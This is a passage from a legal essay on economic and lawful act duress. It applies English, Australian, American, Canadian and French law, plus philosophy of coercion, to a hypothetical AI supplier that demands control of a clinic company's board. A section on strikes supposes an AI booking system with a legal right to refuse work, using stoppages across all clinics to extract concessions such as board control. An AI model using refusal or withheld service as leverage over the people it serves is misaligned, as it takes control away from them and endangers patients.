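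A supplier that wanted lasting power would be more secure if it obtained that power through an Act of Parliament, because English courts do not set aside Acts over how they were passed. In *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), a man claimed that the railway board had obtained a private Act by misleading Parliament, and that the Act had deprived him of land beside a disused line. The House of Lords refused to investigate. If courts will not set aside an Act for fraud on Parliament, they will not do so for economic pressure on its members either. The Bill of Rights 1689 also prevents courts from questioning debates and proceedings in Parliament, so a judge could not ask members why they voted as they did.

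The judges' reason is that elected members, not courts, should answer for legislation. *Ban on Prisoners talking to Journalists unlawful* records that Lord Hoffmann called the constraints on Parliament "ultimately political, not legal". He added that Parliament must openly face what it is doing, so courts will not read general or ambiguous words as overriding fundamental rights. A judge could therefore refuse to read an Act giving the pension supplier "all necessary powers" as allowing it to search people's homes, but would have to apply an Act that clearly allowed such searches.

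Parliament could repeal the Act later, because no Parliament can bind the next one. In theory, that makes an Act easier to undo than the clinics' agreement. But members who voted for the Act because pensioners would otherwise go unpaid would have the same reason not to repeal it.

### Treaties

States that give up power to other states usually do so by treaty. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter. The article would void an agreement like the one Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha signed in March 1939 after Germany threatened to bomb Prague. Unlike a contract signed under duress, such an agreement would have no effect even if the victim never objected.

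The drafters of Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties deliberately left out economic pressure. Some members of the International Law Commission, which drafted the article, wanted to cover other kinds of pressure, such as a threat to strangle a country's economy, but the Commission limited it to the kind of force the UN Charter prohibits. At the Vienna conference in 1968, 19 states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed an amendment to define force as including economic and political pressure. Several had recently been colonies and thought richer countries could dictate terms to them without sending soldiers.

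Western governments objected that such a rule would have no clear limit. States nearly always negotiate with unequal economic power, so a government that came to dislike a treaty could claim that it had signed under pressure. The sponsors did not press their amendment to a vote, and in return the conference adopted a declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration does not make any treaty void. Half a century later, Lord Hodge made an argument about commercial contracts similar to the Western governments' objection.

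The reported threat to cut Ukraine off from Starlink would therefore probably not have invalidated the minerals agreement, even if soldiers would have died without the service, because the United States was not threatening to attack anyone. A company could not obtain a treaty by making such a threat, since the Convention governs treaties between states. But a government could threaten to withdraw its companies' AI services to obtain one, and Article 52 would not apply as long as it threatened no force.

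### How much contract law could reach

Suppose the pension supplier wanted power as well as money and asked the ministry to double its fee, let it decide who qualifies for a pension, end an investigation into its accounts, and ask Parliament for an Act protecting it from lawsuits. The law of duress would apply directly only to the contract for the fee, and the ministry would probably lose. A promise to let the supplier decide who qualifies would be invalid without authority from Parliament, and the ministry could withdraw any authority given under the 1994 Act. A court could review the decision to end the investigation, though after *Corner House* it might well uphold it, but no court could undo the Act protecting the supplier from lawsuits.

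Contract law could therefore undo only a small part of a transfer of public power, and that part would be the easiest to reverse in other ways. A supplier with good lawyers would ask for legislation wherever it could, because legislation is the concession a court is least able to undo.

Unlike the clinics, a government can defend itself by changing what is lawful. In April 2025 the Chinese owner of British Steel was planning to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. Ministers recalled Parliament on a Saturday, and it passed an Act that day letting them order the company to keep the furnaces running. Parliament could do the same to an AI supplier that threatened to stop paying pensions. The threatened act would then be unlawful, and the supplier would lose its main protection under *Times Travel*. But the furnaces were in Lincolnshire, and their workers wanted to keep them lit. An order to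 keep an AI system running would be much harder to enforce if the supplier's servers and engineers were all abroad.

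## Would another test or another country's law give a different answer?

In both cases, the AI supplier says it will renew the clinic company's contract only if it gets a majority of the board, and will otherwise give 2 months' notice. If the supplier does nothing more than that (the plain demand), the company loses under both tests in *Times Travel*. The company has a better but unsettled case if the supplier had promised to keep a backup running, the company postponed its replacement system because of that promise, and the supplier then shut the backup down (the backup case).

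Judges and scholars have proposed about ten other tests, and some countries have wider rules than England. Several of these would help the company in the backup case, but few would help it against the plain demand, and those few are the hardest to keep from applying to ordinary bargains.

### Is the demand normal or proportionate?

Hugh Beale, the editor of the textbook *Chitty on Contracts*, suggested that a lawful threat might be duress if the demand goes "substantially beyond what is normal or legitimate" in business. Mr Justice Warren used this test at the *Times Travel* trial, and the agency won. The clinic company would probably win under it too, even against the plain demand, because clinics normally pay for booking software with money. A bank that insists on choosing directors before it rescues a failing company is risking its own money, whereas a supplier paid a monthly fee risks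 little.

Lord Burrows rejected the test because of its uncertainty. Another problem is that what is normal can change. If several AI suppliers obtained seats on their customers' boards, demanding a seat would start to look normal, so the test would give the least protection when the practice was most common. A court could rely on the word "legitimate" instead, but it would then need another way to decide what was legitimate.

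James Edelman, a judge of the High Court of Australia, and Elise Bant would ask whether the threat is out of proportion to the legitimate interest behind the demand. *Norreys v Zeffert* (1939) shows how this might work. A gambler had not paid his betting debts, and the judge thought that reporting him to Tattersalls, which dealt with betting disputes, would protect bookmakers' legitimate interests, but that reporting him to his social club would simply injure him. Garske (2026), in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure*, reports that most recent Australian authority favours a test of this kind.

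The AI supplier has a legitimate interest in a good price, but control of 40 clinics goes far beyond that. However, Edelman and Bant would almost never apply their test to a commercial threat that competition law allows, so the company's claim would probably still fail.

Garske objects that the test ignores how the threatening party got its power. He imagines a variation on *The Cenk K* in which Tube City gets its substitute ship from a different owner, who once broke an unrelated contract with Tube City and will supply the ship only if Tube City waives its claim for that breach. The threat and the interest behind it are the same as in the real case, but this owner did nothing to leave Tube City without a ship.

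The clinic example has the same problem. The plain demand and the backup case involve the same threat and the same demand, so a court comparing only those two things would have to decide both cases the same way. Edelman and Bant treat a lack of good faith as evidence of disproportion, which would let them distinguish the cases. Garske replies that nothing in the wording of their test explains why it would be. I think he is right, because the supplier's interest in controlling the board is no smaller after it has broken a promise.

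Shmilovits would treat pressure as illegitimate when the threat does not suit the kind of deal the parties are making. For example, a threat to prosecute a forger does not suit negotiations over a guarantee, but a refusal to sell is part of negotiating any sale. He considers this definition relatively easy to apply, but in the clinic example the answer depends on how the court describes the deal. A threat not to renew suits the renewal of a software contract, while a threat to stop the prescribing checks does not suit a transfer of control over a company. The supplier would put everything in one document, as the airline did with the waiver and the new agency contract, and the court would need a further rule to choose between the descriptions.

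### How did the supplier get its leverage?

In the High Court's *Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Saeed Bin Shakhboot Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018), Lord Justice Leggatt proposed a test for lawful threats that covers the means as well as the demand. The sheikh had invested in Kent's hotel business and an online travel company. According to RPC's *Good faith / duress* (2018), a law firm's summary, the businesses got into financial difficulty, and in 2012 the sheikh's representatives tried to separate his interests from Kent's and recover his money. Kent signed two agreements after meetings at which they allegedly threatened him with violence. Gatehouse Law's *Opportunistic conduct and good faith* describes it as a rare case in which a defence of physical duress succeeded, so Leggatt did not need that test to decide it.

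He adapted the test from the crime of blackmail, but replaced the accused person's beliefs with an objective standard. A lawful threat would be illegitimate if:

1. the person making it had no reasonable grounds for the demand; and
2. reasonable and honest people would not think the threat a proper way to back up the demand.

Under this test, the court would not need to find out what anyone at the supplier believed, which would help if an AI system made the demand on its own. The main objection, from Lord Burrows, is that people disagree about what is reasonable. Leggatt thought the standard was high enough to limit this problem because courts would intervene only when the demand and the means were "completely indefensible".

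Against the plain demand, the company might satisfy the first condition but would probably fail the second, because giving the notice a contract requires is an ordinary way to pressure a customer. It should satisfy both in the backup case. Reasonable and honest people would hardly approve of the threat when the supplier's broken promise had left the clinics unable to refuse.

*Al Nehayan* also suggests another way for the company to win. Leggatt held that the joint venture included an implied duty of good faith, and that the sheikh had broken it. If the clinics' contract included such a duty, the threat might be a breach of contract, and the company could claim ordinary duress. But judges mostly imply this duty into contracts for long, cooperative relationships, and are reluctant to use it to restrict an express right to end a contract.

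Three academic proposals also consider how the supplier behaved before the threat:

- Iona Branford and Jodi Gardner would treat a lawful threat as illegitimate when it is directly related to earlier unlawful conduct by the person making it. The company would lose against the plain demand but could win the backup case if the promise was binding. Garske objects that Times Travel would have won under this test, because the airline had broken its contract by withholding commission.
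- Michael Dimarco and Alexander du Maurier would ask whether the threatening party intentionally created or increased the other side's vulnerability and then used it. The company would win the backup case if the supplier had scrapped the backup in order to weaken it. Garske thinks this test would also have given Times Travel the win, because the airline cut its tickets on purpose.
- Cooney and Sanderson, in *Illegitimate Pressure in the Law of Duress*, would weigh four factors: how reasonable the demand was, how reasonable the threat was, whether the threatening party acted in good faith, and whether it exploited the other side's vulnerability. The company would have a strong backup case, but the factors point in different directions on the plain demand. The supplier would have made an extreme demand and exploited the clinics' weakness, but by an ordinary threat and without lying. Garske's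 objection is that a court would have no overall standard for settling such a conflict.

Garske prefers Lord Hodge's test of unconscionable conduct, but describes one of its categories more broadly than Lord Hodge did. He says manoeuvring is illegitimate when it substantially results from unlawful or dishonest conduct, and he does not require the victim to have given up an existing claim. His example is *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), in which a woman moved to Australia to marry a wealthy property developer. Eleven days before the wedding, after her family had arrived from Eastern Europe, he told her it would go ahead only if she signed a prenuptial agreement. The High Court of Australia set the agreement aside on other grounds, but Garske thinks there is a strong argument that the case also involved lawful act duress.

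On this view, the company would probably win the backup case, because the supplier's broken promise had left it no choice but to agree. The Australian example is weaker than Garske suggests, however. The developer had told the woman much earlier that she would have to sign something, so it is hard to call his delay dishonest. English judges may also be less willing to go beyond Lord Hodge's two categories. In *Jewkes v Watson* (2023), a High Court judge struck out a claim partly because it fit neither.

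Some lawyers worry that a test of unconscionable conduct would merge duress with equity's rules on unconscionable bargains. Tamblyn warned in *Contracting Under Lawful Act Duress* (2010) that lawful act duress should not become just a label for cases that other doctrines already cover. Garske answers that the rules on unconscionable bargains protect people whose weakness seriously affects their judgment. The liquidators in *Borrelli* and Tube City in *The Cenk K* understood what they were signing, so they would have lost without the doctrine of duress.

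New Zealand courts also treat illegitimate pressure as unconscionable conduct, and *Dold v Murphy* (2020) shows how high the standard is. Murphy owned 6.2 per cent of a company for which a buyer had offered 112 million Australian dollars, so his share was worth about 6.9 million. His two partners each paid him an extra 2 million to get his agreement, which raised his total to about 10.9 million. The Court of Appeal said that a threat not to make a contract was most unlikely to be illegitimate by itself. The clinic company would therefore lose if it challenged the plain demand, but the backup case would still be arguable, because Murphy had not misled his partners.

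### Would the supplier really have left?

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a different test from American law. He thinks a threat of lawful action should count as coercion only when it is "contrived", meaning that the person would not have taken the action if they had been unable to make any threat. A shop owner who tells customers she is closing because she is losing money is giving a warning. A supplier makes a contrived threat if it threatens to drop a profitable customer it would otherwise have kept, in order to get something from that customer.

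The clinic company could win under this test even against the plain demand if it showed that the supplier would otherwise have continued the service for the usual fee. It could point to other clinic groups that had renewed without giving up board seats. Times Travel might have won too, because Warren found that the airline clearly did not want to lose its agents.

Elhauge's definition, taken by itself, also covers much ordinary bargaining. A landlord may threaten to find a new tenant unless the rent goes up by £50 a month, even though he would keep the current tenant at the old rent. Few people would want a court to undo the new lease because he was bluffing. The test identifies something important about the supplier's conduct, but a court would still need to distinguish the supplier's demand for control from the landlord's demand for £50.

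### Abolishing lawful act duress

The clinic company would get less protection if courts abolished lawful act duress, as Davies and Day recommended, or kept only Virgo's stricter test of unconscionable conduct for lawful threats. It would lose against the plain demand under either proposal. In the backup case, it could still rely on damages or ordinary duress if the promise was binding. Under Virgo's test, it could also argue that the supplier's conduct was unconscionable.

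The Court of Appeal of New South Wales has rejected lawful act duress. In *Australia and New Zealand Banking Group v Karam* (2005), the directors of a struggling company had given a bank personal guarantees and mortgaged their own property to it in return for financial help. The court upheld the agreements and said that limiting duress to unlawful conduct would avoid the vagueness of terms like "illegitimate pressure". A victim of a lawful threat would have to rely on undue influence, unconscionable conduct or a statute.

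But Australian law is not settled. Appeal courts in Victoria and Western Australia accept lawful act duress, and the High Court of Australia left the question open in *Thorne v Kennedy*, so the clinic company's rights might depend on which state's law governed its contract.

An Australian clinic company could also rely on section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which bans unconscionable conduct in supplying goods or services and protects businesses as well as consumers. A court may consider each side's bargaining strength, any unfair tactics, and whether the supplier's conditions were reasonably necessary to protect its legitimate interests. Control of the board is hard to justify as a necessary condition of supplying booking software, so the company could make a serious argument even against the plain demand.

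A business claiming unconscionable conduct under Australian law could not be confident of winning. In *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings* (2003), the owners of a fish and chip shop needed to renew their lease so that they could sell the business, and the landlord agreed to renew only if they dropped their legal claims against it. The High Court of Australia held that this was not unconscionable. The case concerned an earlier and narrower provision, but the landlord's position was very similar to the airline's in *Times Travel*.

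### American and Canadian law

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) is a summary of contract law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. American courts often follow it but do not have to. Under section 175, a person can undo a contract if an improper threat caused them to sign and left them no reasonable alternative. Section 176 defines "improper" in two ways.

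Under subsection (1), some threats are improper whatever the terms of the deal. They include threats to commit a crime or tort, to bring a criminal prosecution, to sue in bad faith, or to break the duty of good faith and fair dealing in an existing contract with the victim. Lord Hodge thought the prosecution rule matched the English family cases. The good-faith rule would probably not help the clinics, because American courts are generally unwilling to let that duty override an express right to end a contract.

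Subsection (2) covers other threats, but only if the resulting exchange is not on fair terms. The victim must also show one of three things:

- The threatened act would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person making the threat.
- Earlier unfair dealing by the person making the threat made it significantly more effective.
- The person making the threat was otherwise using power for illegitimate ends.

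The clinic company would have a good argument against the plain demand. The exchange is probably unfair, because the company would give up control just to keep a service it already pays for. The supplier would also gain little by losing a paying customer. The backup case fits the rule about earlier unfair dealing almost exactly.

In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a municipal water company refuses to supply a developer unless the developer pays far more to extend the water mains than similar customers do. The developer has no reasonable alternative and agrees, but can undo the contract because the company used its power to refuse service for illegitimate ends. This result looks very different from Lord Hodge's view that a monopolist may impose harsh terms. But American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve the public without unfair discrimination, which may explain the result,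 and an AI supplier usually has no such duty.

American courts do not always apply the Restatement as generously as its wording allows. Many repeat the rule that a threat to do something one has a legal right to do is not duress. The company would have a better chance than in England, but it could still lose.

James Gordley, in *Economic Duress in Labor Contracts* (2023), would change the remedy as well as the test. He imagines a sinking ship whose owner promises the only rescuer 99 per cent of the cargo's value, though the rescue is safe and cheap. Gordley thinks the rescue was worth having even at that price, so the court should reduce the price and keep the contract. If a court did the same for the clinics, it could set a fair fee for the service and remove the supplier's right to appoint directors. The clinics would keep their booking system, which rescission could not guarantee. But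 the court would have to decide what the service was worth, and the supplier could still leave when the renewed contract allowed it.

In Canada, the New Brunswick Court of Appeal doubted whether the victim should have to prove that the pressure was illegitimate. In *Greater Fredericton Airport Authority v NAV Canada* (2008), the company that runs Canada's air navigation services refused to install equipment unless the airport paid for it, though their contract did not require the airport to pay. The court thought judges could not say clearly when pressure becomes illegitimate, and it concentrated instead on whether the airport had a practical alternative and had really consented.

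If courts applied this approach to renewals, the clinic company would win against the plain demand. But NAV Canada was changing the terms of an existing contract, and the court did not have to consider a supplier that was free to leave. Ontario courts still require illegitimate pressure, and Lord Hodge thought their approach appeared to be the dominant one in Canada.

### Dependence in French law

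French law has a rule specifically about dependence. Article 1143 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2016, treats the abuse of dependence as a form of *violence*, the French equivalent of duress. A person who wants a court to annul a contract under this article has to prove four things:

1. They were in a state of dependence on the other party.
2. The other party abused it.
3. They would not have made the commitment without this pressure.
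4. The other party gained a manifestly excessive advantage.

Two earlier decisions of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private disputes, shaped the rule. The first, in 2000, involved a garage owner who had accepted an insurer's settlement after a fire and later said that his finances had forced him to. The court held that economic pressure could be *violence*. The second, in 2002, involved an employee who had given her publisher the rights to a dictionary when the company was planning redundancies. A lower court had annulled the transfer, but the Cour de cassation reversed that decision. Being an employee was not enough, because the publisher had to have exploited her dependence to profit from her fear of a harm that directly threatened her.

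The clinic company would probably win under Article 1143, even against the plain demand. It depends on the supplier, it would not otherwise have given up control, and a majority of the board is a very large advantage for renewing a software contract. The supplier also made an explicit threat aimed at the company's weakness, and there was no such threat in the dictionary case. This weakens any argument that the supplier only used its freedom not to renew.

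The company could also argue under French commercial law that the notice was too short. A business can be liable for ending an established commercial relationship without enough notice, and a court may find the notice too short even when the contract allows it. A supplier that gives 18 months' notice is safe from this claim. If the clinics had used the system for many years, 2 months would probably be too short, so the threat to leave would itself be unlawful. But the usual remedy is damages, so the clinics might still lose the service.

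These rules would rarely help clinics in England. A supplier that writes its own standard contract can choose English law, and two businesses with no connection to France have no reason to expect a French court to hear their dispute.

The table gives the likely results under the main tests and laws.

| Test or law | Plain demand | Backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Beale | Company probably wins | Company probably wins |
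| Edelman and Bant | Company probably loses | Company probably loses, unless the court counts the supplier's earlier conduct |
| Shmilovits | Depends on how the court describes the deal | Depends on how the court describes the deal |
| Leggatt | Company probably loses | Company probably wins |
| Branford and Gardner | Company loses | Company wins if the promise was binding |
| Dimarco and du Maurier | Company loses | Company wins if the supplier meant to weaken it |
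| Cooney and Sanderson | Unclear | Company probably wins |
| Garske | Company loses | Company probably wins |
| Elhauge | Company wins if the supplier would otherwise have stayed | Company wins if the supplier would otherwise have stayed |
| Abolition, or *Karam* | Company loses | Company has to rely on another claim |
| *Dold v Murphy* | Company loses | Arguable |
| US Restatement, section 176 | Company has a good argument | Company has a strong argument |
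| French Article 1143 | Company probably wins | Company probably wins |

### The price of a wider rule

A wider rule could harm the customers it is meant to protect. Suppose the AI supplier honestly believes that the clinics owe it £300,000, the clinics honestly disagree, and they settle for £150,000 because the supplier says it will not renew otherwise. If the clinics' dependence were enough for duress, they could renew the contract and then ask a court to undo the settlement. Lord Justice Steyn worried about this in *CTN*. A supplier that expected this might refuse to settle and give notice instead. The clinics would then lose a service they might have preferred to pay to keep.

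A rule limited to demands for control would do much less damage, because a supplier could still negotiate over debts and prices. The Restatement and Article 1143 are similarly limited because they require a very one-sided deal as well as pressure, at least when the threat is not improper for some other reason. Neither would let the clinics escape a reasonable price rise just because they had no other supplier.

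A more general objection is that the unconscionability test is too uncertain. Garske answers that judges already use unconscionability in many other areas of law. He compares the test to cricket, whose laws let the umpire penalise anything he considers unfair play without making the rest of the rules useless. He also points out that English judges have had little trouble with recent claims. In *Instagroup v Carroll* (2022), for example, a judge held that a creditor could legitimately threaten to enforce its debts unless it got personal guarantees.

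These cases are weak evidence, because the claimants lost and were complaining about fairly ordinary commercial threats. They show that judges can easily reject a bad claim, but not that businesses could predict the result of a good one. Singapore's Court of Appeal was more pessimistic in *BOM v BOK* (2018), a dispute about a trust that a wife had persuaded her husband to sign. It refused to combine duress and undue influence into one doctrine of unconscionability because it could find no workable criteria for applying such a doctrine.

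Uncertainty is also less of a problem when the outcome depends on facts the supplier knows. A supplier knows whether it promised a backup and whether it told the truth about it, so it can avoid being caught by most of the tests that would help the company in the backup case. It is much harder to predict whether a judge will think a demand abnormal or a deal unfair. This is a good reason to extend English law to the backup case first. Protection against the plain demand would need a clearer limit, which a statute naming transfers of control would provide better than a general test of fairness.

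### Strikes, and a right for AI systems to refuse work

Beale himself warned that courts must be careful with lawful threats, or "threats commonly used in business (eg of lawful strikes)" would become economic duress. A strike threat resembles the supplier's threat. Suppose the nurses at the 40 clinics threaten to strike unless they get an 8 per cent pay rise. The clinics can't replace them in time, so the company agrees. If pressure and dependence were enough for duress, the company could avoid the strike and then ask a court to undo the pay rise.

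Elhauge's definition would have the same effect unless he limited it in some other way, because nurses who want to keep their jobs would not have stopped work if they could not have made a threat. Beale's test avoids this result, since asking for more pay is normal.

British strike law already distinguishes between demands. Parliament protects unions that organise strikes over matters such as pay and working conditions, provided they follow rules on ballots and notice. If the nurses' union threatened to strike unless it could appoint a majority of the clinics' board, its demand would probably fall outside this protection, as the union's demand did in *The Universe Sentinel*. So a court could ask whether a demand is closely connected to the work or service being withheld, and on that basis treat the AI supplier's demand as illegitimate without endangering ordinary strikes.

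The same question would arise if AI systems had a right to refuse work. If Parliament gave the clinics' booking system this right, along with a legal person who could make agreements for it, a threat to stop work would be lawful. Under *Times Travel*, the system could then probably keep whatever it obtained by the threat, including control of the board. If dependence were enough for duress, however, the company could undo even a promise to stop making the system send misleading letters to patients, and the right would be much less useful.

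Parliament could follow strike law and protect only demands about the system's own work. The system could refuse to write the letters or ask the clinics to use it differently, but it could not use a refusal to dictate who the directors were. The limit would not be perfectly clear, because a system might argue that it needed different directors to stop the clinics from misusing it. Human strikers can make the same argument about bad managers.

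AI systems could also hold out longer than strikers. Nurses lose pay during a strike, which gives them a reason to settle, and the clinics may be able to hire some temporary staff. An AI system might lose nothing by waiting, and copies of it could stop work at all 40 clinics at once. A long notice period would reduce the system's bargaining power. With 9 months' notice, the clinics could hold out until a replacement was ready, but the system would have to spend those months doing work it objected to.

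## If the law upholds the bargain, was the consent free?

A court that upholds a bargain has not necessarily found that both sides made it freely. The clinic company would probably lose a duress claim over the plain demand, where the supplier will renew only in return for a majority of the board, even though the company had no reasonable alternative. English judges used to describe duress as a test of whether the victim's will had given way. On that description, losing a duress claim would suggest that the claimant had chosen freely, but judges have since dropped it because it did not fit the cases.

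### The coerced will

The best-known statement of the older idea is in *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), a Privy Council decision on a Hong Kong dispute. Fu Chip, an investment company that Lau Yiu Long and his brother controlled, agreed to buy the Pao family's company, which owned a 21-storey building. The Paos took payment in Fu Chip shares valued at HK$2.50 each, and promised to keep 60 per cent of them for a year to avoid depressing the price. Lau agreed to buy those shares back at HK$2.50 when the year ended, which protected the Paos if the price fell but left them no gain if it rose. When Mrs Pao realised this, the family refused to complete the sale unless Lau replaced his promise with a simple guarantee against a fall.

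The Paos had no right to refuse. Lau had a lawyer and knew that Fu Chip could sue the Paos and win. But Fu Chip had just joined the stock exchange, and he feared that investors would lose confidence if the deal collapsed, so he and his brother signed the guarantee without protest. The trial judge thought Lau had taken a "calculated risk". The market then crashed and the shares fell to 36 cents. The brothers owed nearly HK$5.4 million under the guarantee on 2.52 million shares, and their claim of duress failed.

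Lord Scarman wrote in *Pao On* that duress is "a coercion of the will so as to vitiate consent", an idea he took from Mr Justice Kerr's judgment in *The Siboen and The Sibotre*. He suggested asking whether the victim had protested, had an alternative, had independent advice, and had tried to escape the contract afterwards. These questions lead to a sensible result for Lau, who had a choice and knew it, but they are a worse guide to the state of someone's will. For example, a father who consults a lawyer before paying his daughter's kidnappers has had independent advice, but he still pays under duress.

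Patrick Atiyah, an Oxford law professor, attacked the idea that duress overbears the victim's will in *Economic Duress and the "Overborne Will"* (1982). Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint has weighed his options and picked the best one, and the worse the threat, the more firmly he means to hand it over. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) quotes Atiyah's remark that "duress is not inconsistent with act and will". Atiyah thought courts should ask which threats people may make, and when someone who gave in may reopen the matter.

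Birks made a similar complaint about *Pao On* in *The Travails of Duress* (1990), calling coercion of the will a "plausible-sounding but inscrutable expression" that only hid a discretion. A judge who says that a claimant's will was coerced has in practice already decided that the pressure was unacceptable, and the phrase lets the judge avoid explaining why.

Birks also thought that *Pao On* had misread an earlier Privy Council case, *Barton v Armstrong* (1973). Armstrong had threatened to have Barton murdered unless Barton arranged for their company to buy Armstrong out. Barton also thought the deal was good for the company and might have signed anyway. The majority released him from the deal because the threats only had to be one of his reasons for signing. Two judges dissented on the facts, but later courts have often quoted their account of the law. People in business sometimes have no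 choice but to act, they wrote, and "Absence of choice in this sense does not negate consent in law". They also required the pressure to be of a kind that the law does not regard as legitimate.

Lord Diplock took the same view in the House of Lords in *The Universe Sentinel* (1982), explaining that a victim of duress consents but may take the consent back. The facts fit this view well. Tug crews kept a tanker in port at Milford Haven for 11 days. The owners' representatives then met union officials in London and agreed to pay US$80,000, including US$6,480 for the welfare fund (US$162 for each of 40 crew members). They knew what they were paying for, and the owners still recovered the welfare fund payment.

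Courts will therefore undo a deal like Barton's even if he might have made it without the threat. Yet they upheld Times Travel's deal even though both sides accepted that the agency had no reasonable alternative. A test of free choice would not produce both results.

### Threat or offer?

In *Coercion* (1969), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave an influential account of when a proposal takes away someone's freedom. He compared the proposal with a baseline, which is what would have happened to the person in the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if refusing would leave them no worse off and accepting would make them better off. Threats can coerce people, while offers normally cannot.

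Nozick imagined a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for $20. One day the dealer says he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. This is a threat, because the addict would otherwise have bought his drugs as usual. In a second case, the police have arrested the usual dealer and a stranger makes the same proposal. The addict is just as desperate, but the stranger is making an offer, because the addict would have had no drugs without him.

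In the clinic example, the supplier has been running the system for a fee, so if the company refuses the supplier's demand, it loses a service it could have expected to keep. Suppose instead that the supplier had gone bankrupt, and a stranger with a compatible system promised to have it running within 2 months in return for a majority of the board. On Nozick's account the stranger would be making an offer, even though the company would lose its clinics by refusing either the supplier or the stranger.

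"Expected" can also refer to what ought to happen. In another of Nozick's examples, an owner beats a slave every morning, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal improves on what the slave can predict, so by that baseline it is an offer, which seems absurd. It is a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat him. Nozick tentatively suggested that when the predicted and moral baselines differ, we should use the one that the person facing the proposal would prefer.

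Under this rule, the plain demand is a threat if the supplier would otherwise have renewed for its usual fee, even if it had no duty to renew. Elhauge's test for contrived threats relies on much the same comparison, so Nozick's rule also has trouble with the landlord who demands another £50 a month from a tenant he would have kept at the old rent.

Alan Wertheimer, another American philosopher, avoided this problem in *Coercion* (1987) by using only a moral baseline, which is what the person is entitled to from whoever makes the proposal. In his view, a proposal coerces someone if it is wrong to make and leaves them no reasonable alternative. He compared a private doctor who will treat a patient only for a fair fee with a public hospital doctor who demands the same fee despite having a duty to treat patients for free. The patient may need treatment just as badly in both cases, but only the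 public doctor threatens to withhold something the patient is owed. Wertheimer would not say that the landlord coerces his tenant, because the tenant has no right to the old rent after the lease ends.

The table applies several baselines to the plain demand. The baseline is a prediction in the first two rows and a moral claim in the other three.

| Baseline | What the company loses by refusing | The proposal is |
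|---|---|---|
| The supplier would have renewed for its usual fee | A service it would have kept | A threat |
| The supplier would have left anyway | Nothing | An offer |
| The supplier ought to renew for a fair fee | A service it should have kept | A threat |
| The supplier ought to give 9 months' notice | 7 months of service it should have had | A threat |
| The supplier owes only the 2 months in the contract | Nothing it had a right to | An offer |

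The row about 9 months' notice shows that even a modest duty not to leave suddenly would turn the proposal into a threat, because with that much notice the clinics could have held out until the replacement arrived. It is hard to believe that a software company must serve a customer for ever, but this duty requires far less.

The supplier would deny that it has any such duty, because the company could have negotiated a longer notice period, probably for a higher fee, and would be getting something it had not paid for. The company could reply that the supplier knew it was running prescribing checks for patients, who had no say in the contract and could be harmed if the checks stopped. Parliament accepted a similar argument when it banned water companies from disconnecting doctors' premises. Wertheimer's account cannot settle this dispute, because people who disagree about what the supplier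 owes will also disagree about whether it coerced the company.

### Judging the person who makes the threat

Kiener and Patterson would assess the conduct of the party applying the pressure rather than the victim's freedom. They borrow two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In the first, a customer threatens to stop coming to a struggling club, which would cost it $1,000, unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that would also cost it $1,000. The owner feels the same pressure and gives in both times, but Dougherty thinks the consent is valid only in the first case. The clinic company would be in a similar position if it faced the same losses from a lawful notice in one case and an unlawful shutdown in the other.

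Kiener and Patterson start from the idea that a person claiming a right under a contract is telling the other party "you owe this to me", and needs the standing to make that demand. They argue that people get this standing by treating the other party as someone who can make their own decisions, and lose it by obtaining agreement through improper pressure. They take this idea from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German legal philosopher, who thought that some wrongs make a person unfit to acquire a right. They compare this to a confession extracted by torture, which the police may not use, whatever the state of the suspect's will.

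This explains why contracts made under duress are voidable rather than void. The victim did agree, and can later decide whether to let the other party rely on the agreement. The same reasoning applies to companies, which have no feelings to examine. The clinics could have a good claim even if their directors voted calmly with a lawyer in the room.

Kiener and Patterson expect the standard of proper conduct to vary with the relationship. A trustee may put almost no pressure on a beneficiary, and a business may not exploit a consumer's inexperience. Commercial parties may bargain hard, but even they may not create distress to exploit it, for example by withholding money they owe. By this standard, the supplier that withheld a £4 million refund and demanded a waiver would have acted improperly, but it would probably keep the waiver under Lord Hodge's test.

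The account is less clear about the plain demand. In one of Kiener and Patterson's examples, a manufacturer urgently needs a machine part, and its regular supplier refuses to deliver for less than five times the usual price. They call this coercive because the supplier "weaponizes the company's vulnerability", although it did not cause the emergency. But they also accept that a supplier may demand a higher price when the parties are making a contract, and object only if it does so after the buyer is locked in. The AI supplier is negotiating a new contract with a customer that is already locked in, so the account supports both calling its demand coercive and calling it acceptable. If exploiting a customer's vulnerability is enough to make a demand coercive, the account comes close to condemning every monopolist who charges a lot, but if it is not enough, the supplier of the machine part did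 nothing wrong.

They have a better point about reasonable alternatives. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished coercive pressure from coercive burden. Pressure is the difference between the cost of refusing and the cost of giving in, and burden is the sum of the two. Suppose the directors value control of the company at £18 million and expect to lose £20 million if the clinics close. The pressure is only £2 million, so a sensible board might well refuse, but the burden is £38 million. If a court asked only whether refusing was reasonable, the supplier could weaken the company's claim by demanding more, because a harsher demand makes refusal look more sensible. English courts do not seem to apply the requirement so mechanically, as *Borrelli* shows.

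In *Contracting under Pressure* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 1997), Stephen Smith, then a law fellow at Oxford, treats wrongdoing and lack of consent as two separate reasons for refusing to enforce a contract, and suggests that only lack of consent should be called duress. Wrongdoing depends on what the threatening party did, but when the objection is lack of consent, he thinks it does not matter why the victim had no alternative. On his view, a court should often refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed because the only available supplier would not otherwise deal with them, even though refusing to deal is not in itself a wrong.

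### Does an upheld bargain show a voluntary transfer?

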